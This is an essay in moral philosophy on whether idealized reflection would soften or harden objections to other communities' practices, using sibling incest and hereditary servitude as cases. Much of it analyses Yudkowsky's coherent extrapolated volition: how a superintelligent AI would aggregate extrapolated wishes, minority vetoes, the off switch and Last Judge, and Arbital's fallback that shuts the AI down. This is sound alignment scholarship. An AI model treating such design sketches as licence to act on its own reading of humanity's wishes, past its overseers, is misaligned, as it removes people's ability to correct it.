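# Would idealized reflection dissolve or intensify objections to other people's ways of life?

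## What it means for an objection to survive reflection

People often disapprove of how others live in communities that ask nothing of them and that they will never visit. They may object to sexual practices, worship, diet, the upbringing of children or the treatment of servants. Some of this disapproval rests on mistakes and some on conviction, and the person who disapproves can seldom say how much rests on each. To find out what such attitudes are worth, philosophers imagine the same person with more facts, more arguments, more self-knowledge and more exchange with others, and ask what that person would then think. This imagined improvement is called idealized reflection, and what someone would want at the end of it is that person's extrapolated volition. One family of ethical theories defines what is valuable for a person by what the improved version of that person would value. In 2004,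 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which a powerful AI would act on the wishes on which humanity's extrapolated volitions agree.

Reflection might make people milder, because much hostility depends on ignorance, but it might also give them more to object to by revealing victims they didn't know about. Two cases illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a distant community accepts sexual relationships between consenting adult siblings. In the second, a distant community keeps some of its members in hereditary servitude. They owe labour to the families their parents served, they may not leave, and their children inherit the obligation.

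The servitude case has real counterparts in slavery and serfdom, and the sibling case has some too. Papyri from one district of Roman Egypt document 102 marriages, 20 of them between full brothers and sisters, though at least one historian has argued that one partner in such couples was usually adopted. In modern Germany, a Leipzig man who had four children with his sister spent several years in prison. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that parliament could punish sibling incest to protect the family, the weaker partner and the health of any children. In *Incest Prohibition* (2014), the German Ethics Council, an expert body that advises the government and parliament, collects testimony from half-siblings who first met as adults. They described blackmail by relatives and fear for their jobs and their children. One of them did not want to present the relationship as a model or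 discuss it in public, only to live in peace.

### Objecting, interfering and putting up with things

An objection is a judgment that what others do is wrong or bad, whether or not the objector would act on it. It can be harm-based, resting on the belief that the practice hurts or wrongs someone, or disgust-based, resting on revulsion at the act even where nobody can point to a victim. Most objections to sexual relationships between siblings seem to mix the two.

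Interference, by contrast, means using force, law, pressure or bargaining power to stop or change what others do. The German prosecutions were interference, and so was Britain's pressure on other countries to give up slavery, which Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) cites as a case of outside pressure changing what societies do and profess. The term is neutral, since interference can persecute people or free them.

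A person who objects to a practice usually also wants the people who follow it to live differently. A preference about how other people live among themselves is called meddlesome, though some writers call it "nosy" or "external". The word "external" comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who in 1977 distinguished a personal preference, for one's "own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities", from an external preference about how goods and opportunities are distributed to other people. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, repeats Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may have a personal preference for the exclusion because it improves his own chances, an external one because he despises black people, or quite possibly both.

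Dworkin's category of external preferences includes affection as well as contempt, and moral disapproval of a neighbour's sex life or politics. An outsider's wishes that the servants go free and that the siblings part are both external. Chang points out that the category's boundary is unclear, because every external preference becomes personal if the satisfaction of seeing other people live properly counts as a "good" one enjoys. Dworkin must have meant something narrower by "good", perhaps only what a person experiences directly.

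Dworkin drew the line because he wanted governments that add up their citizens' preferences to leave out the external ones. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), he supposes that a constitution counts everyone's preferences equally, but many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If officials count that wish, Sarah ends up with much more than her share, just as she would under a constitution that openly favoured her. Counting a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less would leave Jews with less than their share, and counting the wish to ban a sexual practice as degrading would do the same to people who want to engage in it. Dworkin argues that each such preference contradicts the equality that made it seem fair to add up preferences at all.

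The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving external preferences out is "undercounting", because it denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang concedes that Dworkin's talk of double counting assumes what it should prove, but keeps the distinction, partly because a government that counts every preference must let its policies depend on how popular a belief is, even one that might "prove illogical upon reflection". Dworkin's filter and idealized reflection both address this problem, but the filter excludes external preferences as a class without examining them, while people who reflect on theirs may end up holding some more strongly. If even a few survive, they raise a separate problem, because Amartya Sen's theorem on liberty and unanimous preference depends on preferences of this kind.

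To tolerate a practice is to leave it alone for other reasons while still objecting to it. The political theorist Preston King analysed the components of toleration in 1976, and the German philosopher Rainer Forst has given the analysis its best-known form. In *Toleration and Democracy*, Forst (2017) names three components. The objection component is the judgment that the practice is false or bad, without which there is only indifference or approval. The acceptance component supplies positive reasons for putting up with the practice, which override the objection without removing it. The rejection component sets the limit of toleration, where the reasons against the practice outweigh the reasons for allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, also by Forst, accordingly distinguishes what a person agrees with, what they find wrong but tolerable, and what they find intolerable.

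On that account, someone who puts up with a practice only because he lacks the power to stop it is enduring it, not tolerating it. But a powerless person can still be tolerant if he would decline to use that power once he had it. Whether a distant outsider tolerates the siblings therefore depends on whether he would stop them if he could.

### Three results, and an ambiguity

Reflection can move a practice across either border of Forst's map, or leave it where it is. The objection may disappear because the belief or feeling behind it has gone. It may remain while reasons for restraint outweigh it, which is toleration. Or it may grow until interference seems required.

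There is some reason to think that the middle region is narrow. Heyd (1996), in *Toleration*, describes the modern idea of toleration as squeezed from both ends, because people now regard some things as violations that nobody should put up with and many others, such as a neighbour's religion, as none of their business. Bernard Williams, writing in the same volume, raised the possibility that toleration will turn out to have been "an interim value" between an age that suppressed every deviation and an age that sees no deviation anywhere. That is a conjecture about liberal societies over three centuries, and careful thinkers might not change in the same way. Even liberal societies have certainly not come to regard servitude as just another way of life.

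The claim that reflection would make people "more tolerant" is ambiguous. It could mean that a person stops minding the siblings, or that the person minds them as much as ever but has found better reasons to leave them alone. Researchers also use the word in both senses. According to Verkuyten, Yogeeswaran and Adelman (2019), in *Intergroup Toleration and Its Implications for Culturally Diverse Societies*, most social psychologists treat tolerance as openness or the absence of dislike, while philosophers and political scientists mean putting up with what one dislikes.

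Disliking a group and being unwilling to put up with it do not always go together. Verkuyten and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which middle-school pupils took lessons on the norms and principles of democracy. The pupils became more willing to put up with groups they disliked, but also came to dislike those groups more. The lessons would count as a failure to a psychologist who measured tolerance as the absence of dislike, but as a success to a political scientist who measured it as willingness to put up with disliked groups. Researchers in Western Europe have also found people who view Muslims favourably but support a ban on headscarves.

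Whether an objection disappears or is merely overridden matters even if the people objected to are left alone either way. One reason is durability. Some toleration rests on a balance of power, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group which tolerates another for that reason may stop when the balance shifts in its favour. An objection that has disappeared does not return when the group gains the power to act on it. Another reason is that some objections should be given up, not just overridden. If a racist counts as tolerant whenever he restrains himself, then the stronger the impulses he restrains, the more tolerant he is, which is absurd. Forst concludes that the racist needs to lose his belief and that nobody should ask him for tolerance. John Horton, another contributor to Heyd's volume, defines toleration so that restraint counts only where the objection has good grounds.

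The German debate over sibling incest did not address that question. In the council's press release, *A majority in the Ethics Council recommends a revision to Section 173* (2014), the majority held that criminal law is the wrong instrument for maintaining a social taboo and that adult siblings' right to sexual self-determination weighs more than the family as an abstract good. In Forst's terms, this argument strengthened the acceptance component without changing the objection, so a person could agree with it and keep the taboo. Nine members dissented, arguing that distinct family roles matter for the development of personality and that the law should protect them. The Justice Ministry declined to change the law (Engel 2014, *Social taboo*).

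### What reflection consists of

"Reflection" covers several operations, and they need not push the same way:

- Correcting facts: finding out what the others actually do and who, if anyone, gets hurt.
- Imagining the other side: picturing vividly what the practice is like for each person who lives with it.
- Examining disgust: asking where a feeling of revulsion comes from and whether one wants to follow it.
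- Widening the moral circle: counting the interests of beings whom one had ignored or discounted.
- Arguing with opponents: hearing the best case against one's view and repairing the contradictions it exposes.

Correcting people's factual errors is a less contentious way to idealize their reflection than widening their moral circle. Correcting errors mostly helps people apply values they already hold, and few would refuse it. Widening the moral circle may change the values themselves, and then it is fair to ask why the changed person's judgment should have authority over the original person's.

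### An illustrative sum

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep the operations apart. It is a teaching device, and its numbers are invented:

pressure to interfere = p·w·h + d + i − r

Here p is the probability that the practice harms someone, w is the weight the outsider gives to the victims (1 means full weight), and h is the size of the harm. The letter d stands for disgust, i for attachment to an ideal of how people should live, and r for reasons for restraint. Everything before r makes up the objection. If it is zero, the outsider has no objection. If it is above zero but no higher than r, the outsider tolerates the practice. If it is higher than r, interference begins to look required.

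| Case | Sum | Objection | Pressure to interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings, before reflection | 0.5·1·4 + 5 + 1 − 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Siblings, after reflection | 0.1·1·4 + 1 + 1 − 3 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Servitude, before reflection | 0.6·0.2·10 + 0 + 1 − 3 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Servitude, after reflection | 0.95·1·10 + 0 + 1 − 3 | 10.5 | 7.5 |

Reflection can weaken one objection and strengthen another. On first hearing of the siblings, the outsider thinks harm is as likely as not and feels strong disgust. If the harm then proves unlikely and the outsider, on reflection, no longer endorses most of the disgust, the pressure to interfere falls from 5 to −0.6. In the servitude case, the outsider is at first only vaguely aware of hardship, gives the servants a fifth of the weight a neighbour would get, and leaves the community alone. Once the outsider knows the facts and gives the servants full weight,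 the pressure rises from −0.8 to 7.5.

The result also depends heavily on individual steps. If the facts about the siblings are corrected but the disgust stays at 5, the pressure is 3.4, so the outsider would still want to stop them. The disgust has to fall below 1.6, roughly a third of its starting strength, before the outsider would hold back. The objection is still 2.4 at the end, so the outsider tolerates the siblings but is not indifferent. With the servants, better facts alone raise the pressure only to −0.1, while giving them full weight raises it to 4 without any new facts.

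Almost every term is open to dispute. The probability p comes closest to a plain question of fact. The size of the harm, h, depends on what counts as harm. The council's nine dissenters and its majority could agree on every fact about a given couple and still disagree over whether blurred family roles are an injury that the law should prevent. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether w ought to be 1 for people far away, and whether reflection would in fact push it there is a separate question. On d, some hold that revulsion carries moral information and others that it carries none, while psychologists have run experiments on how far it drives moral judgment. The term i can be so large for some people that no loss to anyone outweighs it, and R. M. Hare called such a person a "fanatic".

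A government that followed Dworkin would remove d and i. The pressure against the siblings would then be −1 before any reflection, while the servitude case would still depend on the facts and on the weight given to the servants, whose wish to be free concerns their own lives and so would still count. But Dworkin himself doubted that anyone could remove d and i cleanly. Writing about people who dislike seeing pornography on the street, he argued that taste, self-reproach and moral condemnation are mixed in their motives, and that people's vocabulary for motives is too coarse to separate them. If so, an outsider who tries to disown disgust and keep only principle may be unable to tell them apart.

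The sum holds the restraint term, r, at 3 throughout, although reflection could lower it, or raise it by showing people how badly interventions go wrong. A more serious problem is that subtraction may be the wrong operation, because it allows enough disgust to defeat any fixed amount of restraint. Forst holds that some of the moral reasons for toleration must be of a higher order than the objections they override, and Dworkin treats a right as a trump, which defeats a majority's preferences however strong they are. On either view, a community's disgust at the siblings would not help justify stopping them, however strong it was.

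## How coherent extrapolated volition treats objections to other people's lives

Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to set out what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders knew how to make it do what they intended. Dworkin wanted governments to leave external preferences out of the count, but Yudkowsky excludes no class of wishes in advance and relies on reflection to change the bad ones before anyone acts on them.

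Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, and giving him box A would not help him. A CEV system would extend that reasoning to humankind by modelling people's minds and predicting what they would want after four kinds of improvement. The paper does not discuss meddlesome preferences separately, but each improvement would affect them.

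### The four improvements

If people "knew more", objections that rest on a factual mistake would disappear, just as Fred would stop asking for box A if he knew the diamond was in box B. An outsider who wants the siblings stopped because he overestimates the danger to them would lose that reason. Someone who doesn't intervene for the servants because he thinks they are willing employees would lose his excuse. Yudkowsky also considers a Fred who refuses even to discuss whether the diamond is in box B, but is still indignant when he finds box A empty. This Fred's volition is muddled, and a muddled wish carries less weight. An objector who won't hear any evidence about the siblings, but would be ashamed to have broken up a harmless couple, is muddled in much the same way.

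By stipulation, people who had "thought faster" would also have thought better. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear. The goal stays the same, but the means improve. Someone who wishes to prosecute the siblings could then wish to offer them medical advice instead, but someone who wishes to control them could equally find a more effective way to do it. Better thinking would also expose inconsistencies, such as objecting to the siblings' having children because of a medical risk that one accepts in other couples, though an objector can resolve that inconsistency by objecting to the other couples too.

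The improvement that does most to soften hostility is to consider what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". Fred has now decided to kill a man called Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding that Fred hates Steve and that protecting others is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually learn that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will survive and grow stronger. A Fred with less hatred would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

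A milder case appears in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed. Someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of the goodness of his heart. If he could read a printout of all his emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

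Both examples make the result look easier to reach than it is, because the objections rest only on hostile feelings and Fred already disapproves of acting on such feelings. People who object to servitude may also be bitter towards the masters, but a printout that revealed their bitterness would not remove their reason to object, which is that the servants are not free. By showing which feelings were at work, a printout would get around Dworkin's worry that people cannot disentangle their own motives, but the person would still have to choose which feelings to disown.

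Yudkowsky leaves each person to decide what counts as becoming better. He argues against having the AI simply extrapolate compassion and omit hatred, because the preference for compassion is itself a human judgment, and the AI should extrapolate people's ability to make it. Extrapolation would therefore soften people who wish they hated less. It would also harden a believer who wishes he were less indulgent towards sinners. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to become gentler, but he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless.

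Finally, the AI is to suppose that people "had grown up farther together". Someone who reflected alone would miss what life with others would have taught him, so the AI should also predict how people influence one another. The outsider would then have had years of dealings with siblings and servants. Yudkowsky wants this partly to capture the social forces that make people nicer, and he expects the extrapolated volition to reject some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But social life also spreads contempt. If the AI keeps only the influences that make people nicer, some of the mildness in the extrapolated volition will have been assumed from the start.

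He adds that the AI should extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated, which lets each person exclude some of their own desires. Before working out what Fred wants, the AI checks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition at all. Some people would voluntarily exclude their wishes about strangers' sex lives, which Dworkin wanted governments to exclude by rule. People who consider it a duty to object would keep their objections in.

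### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI that predicted improved wishes would often be unsure of them, or find them hard to explain to the people concerned. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can foresee or compute.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A person may not want a banana if he gets one, and complain if he doesn't.
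- **Distance** is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the present person. At short distance he would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

Fred's change of heart about Steve lies at medium distance. An outsider's change of heart would lie at short distance if he would drop his objection on learning one fact about the siblings, and much further off if he would drop it only after years of argument about the family.

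In ordinary life, Yudkowsky would let people extrapolate one another's volitions only a short distance, because they do it badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's volition. Yudkowsky lets an AI extrapolate further because he thinks humans and AIs call for different precautions. His warning applies to anyone who tells a person who objects to another way of life that an idealized version of him would not object.

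The order of the improvements may matter as much as their number. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a forum post, uses Hitler as an example. If he receives knowledge first, he learns that the things he blamed on Jews had other causes and loses his antisemitism. If he first receives the power to alter himself, he may fear that new knowledge will corrupt him and make his Nazi ideals so fixed that no later discovery can change them. A commenter replies that the AI should follow all the orders and treat the difference between the results as spread. That would reduce the influence of the persecutor's wish, but it would not show that he would give it up. The commenter also concedes that the 2004 paper does not settle how to weight the branches.

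### New objections

Yudkowsky expects reflection to create objections as well as remove them. He wants the AI to look far enough ahead to find the "gasp of horrified realization" when people see that a common practice, which had seemed as normal and harmless as slavery once did, is a crime against humanity. His candidates include sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and buying mass-produced tools. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adds a more ordinary example. If a trustworthy AI reports that a person would not want to eat cows after thinking about it for a while, that person has learned something about whether eating cows is right. They would probably start to object to their neighbours eating cows as well.

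Objections also enter the extrapolation through Yudkowsky's answer to people who think the rest of humanity is too rotten to extrapolate. He replies that extrapolation runs through the part of a person that looks at a dreadful result and thinks, "Yuck, I don't want that to happen," not the part that imagines the result. He means this to be reassuring, and for torture or servitude it is. But in many people that part is also disgusted by the thought of sex between a brother and sister, and the reply gives no reason to trust disgust in one case and not the other.

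Elsewhere Yudkowsky is more suspicious of present revulsion. The America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, he writes, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, perhaps wondering whether abolition was such a good idea if it led there. He is certain that something in a good future would horrify people today. Extrapolation therefore has to keep the revulsion at slavery and remove the revulsion at interracial marriage. Yudkowsky expects it to do so because he believes it favors the good in human nature, though he says he is not sure of this.

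### Strong minorities and the easier "no"

After extrapolating each person's wishes, the AI has to combine them. Yudkowsky later clarified, in a passage quoted on LessWrong, that "coherent" does not mean these wishes will necessarily cohere. The AI should act on the parts that do and keep options open elsewhere. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* nonetheless predicts that better thinking will settle many disputes, and *Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticises it for treating disagreement as a mistake to correct.

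Yudkowsky also argues that kind wishes will add up better than hostile ones. He says the hatreds between Israelis and Palestinians, and between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, reinforce each other like the light in a laser. This works for mutual hatreds, but it fails where many groups that dislike one another share a contempt for the same small minority, as they may for sibling couples, because those hostile wishes add up too.

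Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Support counts for more when it comes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, and opposition counts for less when it is muddled. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to counter agreement than to create it, and he asks for less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about. He gives no formula, but the rules might work as in this example with invented numbers. Among 100 people, each wish counts according to its strength, and counts half as much if it is muddled. The AI could bring something about only if the balance in favour reached 50, but could prevent something if the balance in favour of preventing it reached 10.

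| Proposal | For | Against | Balance | Needed | Does the AI act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the majority's family customs on everyone | 60 × 1 × ½ = 30 | 10 × 5 = 50 | −20 | 50 | No |
| Stop the siblings, counted as preventing a practice | 10 × 5 = 50 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Stop the siblings, counted as bringing about an intervention | 10 × 5 = 50 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 30 | 50 | No |
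| Stop the servitude, counted as preventing a practice | 5 × 10 = 50 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes |

A determined minority can block a lukewarm majority that wants everyone to live its way. But ten determined objectors can also stop the siblings, even though the siblings care twice as much as each objector and the other 88 people don't mind. The result depends on whether the AI's decision counts as a "no" to the siblings' relationship or a "yes" to intervening against it. Both descriptions are accurate, and the rules don't specify which to use. Making every "no" harder to obtain would protect the siblings, but it would also leave the servants unprotected, because they have no outside help in this example and win only because a "no" is easy to obtain.

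Another rule also disadvantages unusual ways of life. Yudkowsky requires the least consensus for the AI to rule out a narrow slice of possible futures, and the most for it to steer humanity into one. Imposing a single way of life on everyone would therefore need overwhelming agreement. Banning one rare practice would need less agreement than almost anything else, because it rules out so few futures. Giving more weight to settled philosophical views also favours confident objectors over tolerant people who are still undecided.

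Distance from people's present thinking weakens the case for promoting something more than the case for forbidding it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's remote descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now could follow. Yudkowsky argues that this is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but that it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. By the same rule, an objection that arises only after a great deal of reflection, and that present people could barely understand, keeps much of its force as a reason to forbid something.

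Yudkowsky called the paper obsolete before he published it. He decided that he had confused the question of how an AI should begin to find out what humanity wants with the question of what sort of world would be pleasant to live in. He now thought the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the second question. At the beginning, he thought, a side that won strongly enough should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole procedure, because people who must compromise about everything can hardly agree to stop compromising. He left the old rules in the paper to show that he was still working on the problem. But if those rules don't apply at the start, the minority loses its power to block the majority just as the majority decides what rules will follow.

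### Individual or collective extrapolation

A different design would avoid these collisions by letting each person's extrapolated wishes govern only that person's life. An objection to the siblings would then have no effect on them. Yudkowsky thinks this scheme might be a good final arrangement but a bad first one. The programmers would have to define who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and their mistakes would be permanent because people extrapolated separately could not revise those rules. A collective AI could hand power to individuals if people turned out to want that, but an individual scheme could not become a collective one.

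Yudkowsky uses infants as a test case. The extrapolated wishes of a six-month-old might not include growing into a human being, since that expectation belongs to its parents and its genes. Under strict individualism, the child might become something else, leaving its parents bereft. Yudkowsky suspects that 95% of people would want to prevent this, and asks whether his critics are sure they don't want a tyranny of that majority.

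Yudkowsky also describes a much uglier case, in which only 20% of people are nice or would become nice on reflection. The other 80% might pass a rule letting anyone with computing power use it for anything, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The 80% would lose nothing by it, so only the 20% would object. The 80% might even vote to strike the 20% from the extrapolation. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility but refuses to rig the procedure against it, because a designer who adjusts the result until it looks right might as well give up on CEV.

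One reader told Yudkowsky that this made them very uncomfortable. He answered that the reader believed in inalienable rights, which hold whatever anyone thinks, but that an AI could learn of such rights only from people who perceive them. He asked whether the reader wanted a small minority's perception of a right to have power over people who didn't share it. "Not over me, but over themselves," the reader replied, then realised that this was a libertarian position and added that libertarians do not impose their wishes on others. Yudkowsky suggested going one step further and not imposing libertarianism on humankind. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design anything that permits coercion. He guessed that humanity would adopt a bill of rights at the next stage, but he would not write one himself because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

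His suggestion treats two kinds of imposition as equivalent when they are not obviously so. An outsider who may not stop the siblings can still live as he likes, but if he stops them, they cannot. The argument from reversibility also has a gap, because a collective scheme can make irreversible choices too. If the 80% exclude the 20%, the minority has no vote with which to return. *Position* (2026) in effect supports the reader's view, since it proposes constraints on AI, including honesty and lawfulness, that not even humanity's extrapolated wishes may override. Such constraints would hold against a bad majority, but they would also hold if the people who wrote them had made a mistake, which is why Yudkowsky avoided them.

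Before the AI acts, a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could likewise stop the project but not direct it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky writes. But the Judge would still have the objections of a present-day person. A broad-minded abolitionist of 1800 might have rejected a future with interracial marriage. Yudkowsky acknowledges this danger, asking whether the past should have a veto over the future, and does not decide whether his theory will need a Judge.

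### Would everyone agree on non-interference?

If extrapolated people agree on anything about one another's lives, non-interference looks like the best candidate. Some defenders of CEV argue that non-interference is far less controversial than any particular vision of the future. People who want to live for centuries could do so without imposing that choice on those who think death gives life its meaning. A participant in the forum discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* expects extrapolated values to include a rule against promoting them over people's present values when the two conflict. Yudkowsky similarly hopes that an AI would set a few comprehensible background rules and leave the details of people's lives alone.

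This argument is fairly strong in the siblings' case, because they care more about their relationship than nearly any outsider does, and most outsiders have something they want others to leave alone. But many people reject non-interference. Some believe that God commands them to convert others, or that women should be subject to men. Expecting all of them to change their minds means believing that more knowledge and argument would persuade them, and it is suspicious when liberals predict that everyone's better self would be a liberal. People who make this prediction might ask which of their own important values reflection would overturn.

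Knowing more would remove some objections to other people's lives. A missionary who wants to save people from hell, for example, would lose that motive if he learned that hell doesn't exist. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that even most dictators would end up wanting a flourishing world, because much of their cruelty serves to keep them in power and few people with intact minds would choose to keep important false beliefs. A commenter objects that someone who has come to see the torment of the wicked as part of a just world may still want a hell after losing faith in God.

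The 2004 paper also contains no example of such an agreement, although *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) finds one in the earlier paper's story about al-Qaeda programmers. The programmers, who fear their own errors, ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, so they look for advice that could rescue even a deeply mistaken person, and arrive at extrapolating the volition of all humanity. Yudkowsky has them accept this procedure because they think it will lead everyone to Islam, whereas *A theory of appropriateness* presents both sides as refraining from imposing their morality. The two sides agree on how to settle the question while each expects to win, much as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree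 on an experiment. Arbital makes that comparison and notes that such agreement is easier to reach before anyone has seen the answer.

In the servitude case, the effect of a non-interference rule depends on whether it protects communities or individuals. A rule against interfering with communities leaves the servants with their masters, while a rule against interfering with individuals lets outsiders free the servants, because the masters are the ones interfering. People would then have to agree on who counts as an individual, which again raises the question of infants, chimpanzees and artificial minds. In Yudkowsky's 80/20 scenario, the callous majority wants non-interference, and the decent minority has the meddlesome preference, because it cares what strangers do with their own computers.

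An AI that stays out for lack of agreement would not enforce non-interference either, because it could restrain an unpopular minority's neighbours only if people agreed on restraining them. A comment on the Arbital page points out that greater wealth might not help. Abundance satisfies people who want happy, normal lives, but many also want the wider world to be a certain way, and those wishes conflict. The forecast of agreement is plausible for what consenting adults do among themselves, but much less plausible wherever someone sees a victim.

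### What the Arbital page changed

The later Arbital page keeps the central idea of CEV but is less ambitious, presenting it as a goal for a project's second AI at the earliest, after a first has carried out a more limited task. It also changes the list of improvements. People would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it could, consider all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The list no longer includes growing up farther together, so an objector would hear every argument about the siblings but wouldn't necessarily spend time with them.

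Arbital proposes combining people's wishes using Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament, whose members have limited influence and can use most of it on the questions they care about most. In its example, most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it. But most people would also gain little from romantic relationships between siblings, so a small group that strongly opposes those could use its influence in the same way, and only the couples and their friends would use theirs to resist. According to a 2023 note, one starting point for the bargaining, in which each member might become dictator at random, would give hostile members far too much power.

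The largest change concerns the bad majority, which the page calls the problem of "selfish bastards". In its example, 90% of extrapolated humanity would accept a world in which people may create artificial persons and hurt them, and the 90% want this enough to outbid everyone else. In 2004 Yudkowsky offered only an off switch and perhaps a few fresh attempts. Arbital adds a fallback in which the AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the project's contributors, whose joint volition may approve or reject the general result but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore others' volitions and welfare. If the contributors' volition also rejects the second result, the AI shuts down.

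According to Arbital, people this filter excludes cannot fairly complain, because they would have acted unilaterally too. But the filter targets callousness, and many people who object to others' lives are not callous. A man who wants to separate the siblings for their own good, and who has thought hard about what they would want on reflection, would stay in the extrapolation with his objection intact.

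## Whether full information and imagination would leave any fanatics

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) spent much of his career on people like the man who has thought hard about what the siblings want and still means to separate them. Hare believed that the logic of moral language limits what such a man can say. If the man knew the facts and fully imagined being each of the siblings, he could still claim that they ought to part, but only if his ideal outweighed their wish to stay together. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare conceded that logic could not defeat the fanatic, who holds to an ideal however much it harms other people or himself. He withdrew most of that concession in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

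After the fall of Singapore in 1942, the Japanese army held Hare prisoner for three and a half years and put him to work on the railway from Siam to Burma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an unpublished paper of 1949–50 in which he imagines being an interpreter in a prison camp, trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men out to work. The interpreter makes the commander picture what the order will do to the men, rather than appealing to moral intuition, and then he can "only leave him to choose". In his later work, Hare asks how much choice the commander has left once he has pictured it.

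### The argument of 1963

Hare's standard example concerns debt. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, under a law that allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. B wonders whether he ought to imprison A. The argument goes as follows:

1. To judge that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it. If B sincerely says "I ought to imprison A", he wants it done, and this desire overrides his others.
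2. A moral judgment applies to every situation of the same general kind, whoever is in which position. Hare calls this universalizability. If B ought to imprison A, then C ought to imprison B.
3. B must therefore ask whether he can prescribe his own imprisonment. He will probably find that he can't, and then he can't say that he ought to imprison A.
4. The argument still applies if B owes nobody anything. He has to say what should happen if he were in A's position, and he has to imagine that position with A's wishes and fears, not his own.

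B could still accept the consequence. He may believe that debtors deserve to suffer and that he would deserve it too. In the chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) distinguishes reconciling interests from pursuing ideals, and takes as his opponents people who trample on the interests of others for the sake of an ideal.

Hare's main example is a Nazi. Hare suggests showing him convincing evidence that he and his wife are the children of Jews. The Nazi could answer, without contradicting himself, that he and his family should then go to the camps. Hare thought hardly any Nazi would say so, because most had never seriously imagined being victims themselves. His 1963 claim that fanatics are rare was therefore a psychological one. *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) criticizes Hare's sharp division between interests and ideals for leaving "no logical bar to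 anybody becoming a fanatic".

### How Hare closed the gap

Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, points out that Hare's 1963 book left room for moral disagreements in which neither side had made a factual or logical mistake, and that in 1981 Hare claimed to exclude them by making two additions to his theory.

Hare holds that fully imagining another person's situation gives us new preferences. Suppose Jane thinks that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam, and Fred is reluctant. On Hare's view, if Jane fully imagines what it is like to be Fred, she acquires a preference, as strong as his, about what should happen if she were in his place. She now has two preferences of her own and decides between them by their strength. If Fred's reluctance is stronger than her original preference, she will stop prescribing the gift.

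The other addition concerns ideals. In a 1976 essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Hare distinguishes a person's role as author of a moral decision from his role as one of the people it affects. As author, he must set aside all his own desires, including his ideals. As an affected person, he may count his ideals, but only on equal terms with what everyone else wants, so it "makes no difference who has the ideal". The Nazi may satisfy his desire to be rid of Jews only if it is intense enough to outweigh all the suffering this would require. Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, and that nobody is ever likely to meet a fanatic "of this heroic stature".

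Hare accepts that if such a fanatic did exist, he ought to get what he wants. He thinks this sounds monstrous because ordinary people need firm, general principles that work in the situations they actually meet, and good principles will make them recoil from helping a Nazi. Only an "archangel", with unlimited knowledge and time, could safely calculate case by case. Hare concludes that the recoil is valuable in practice but is no evidence about a case that will never occur.

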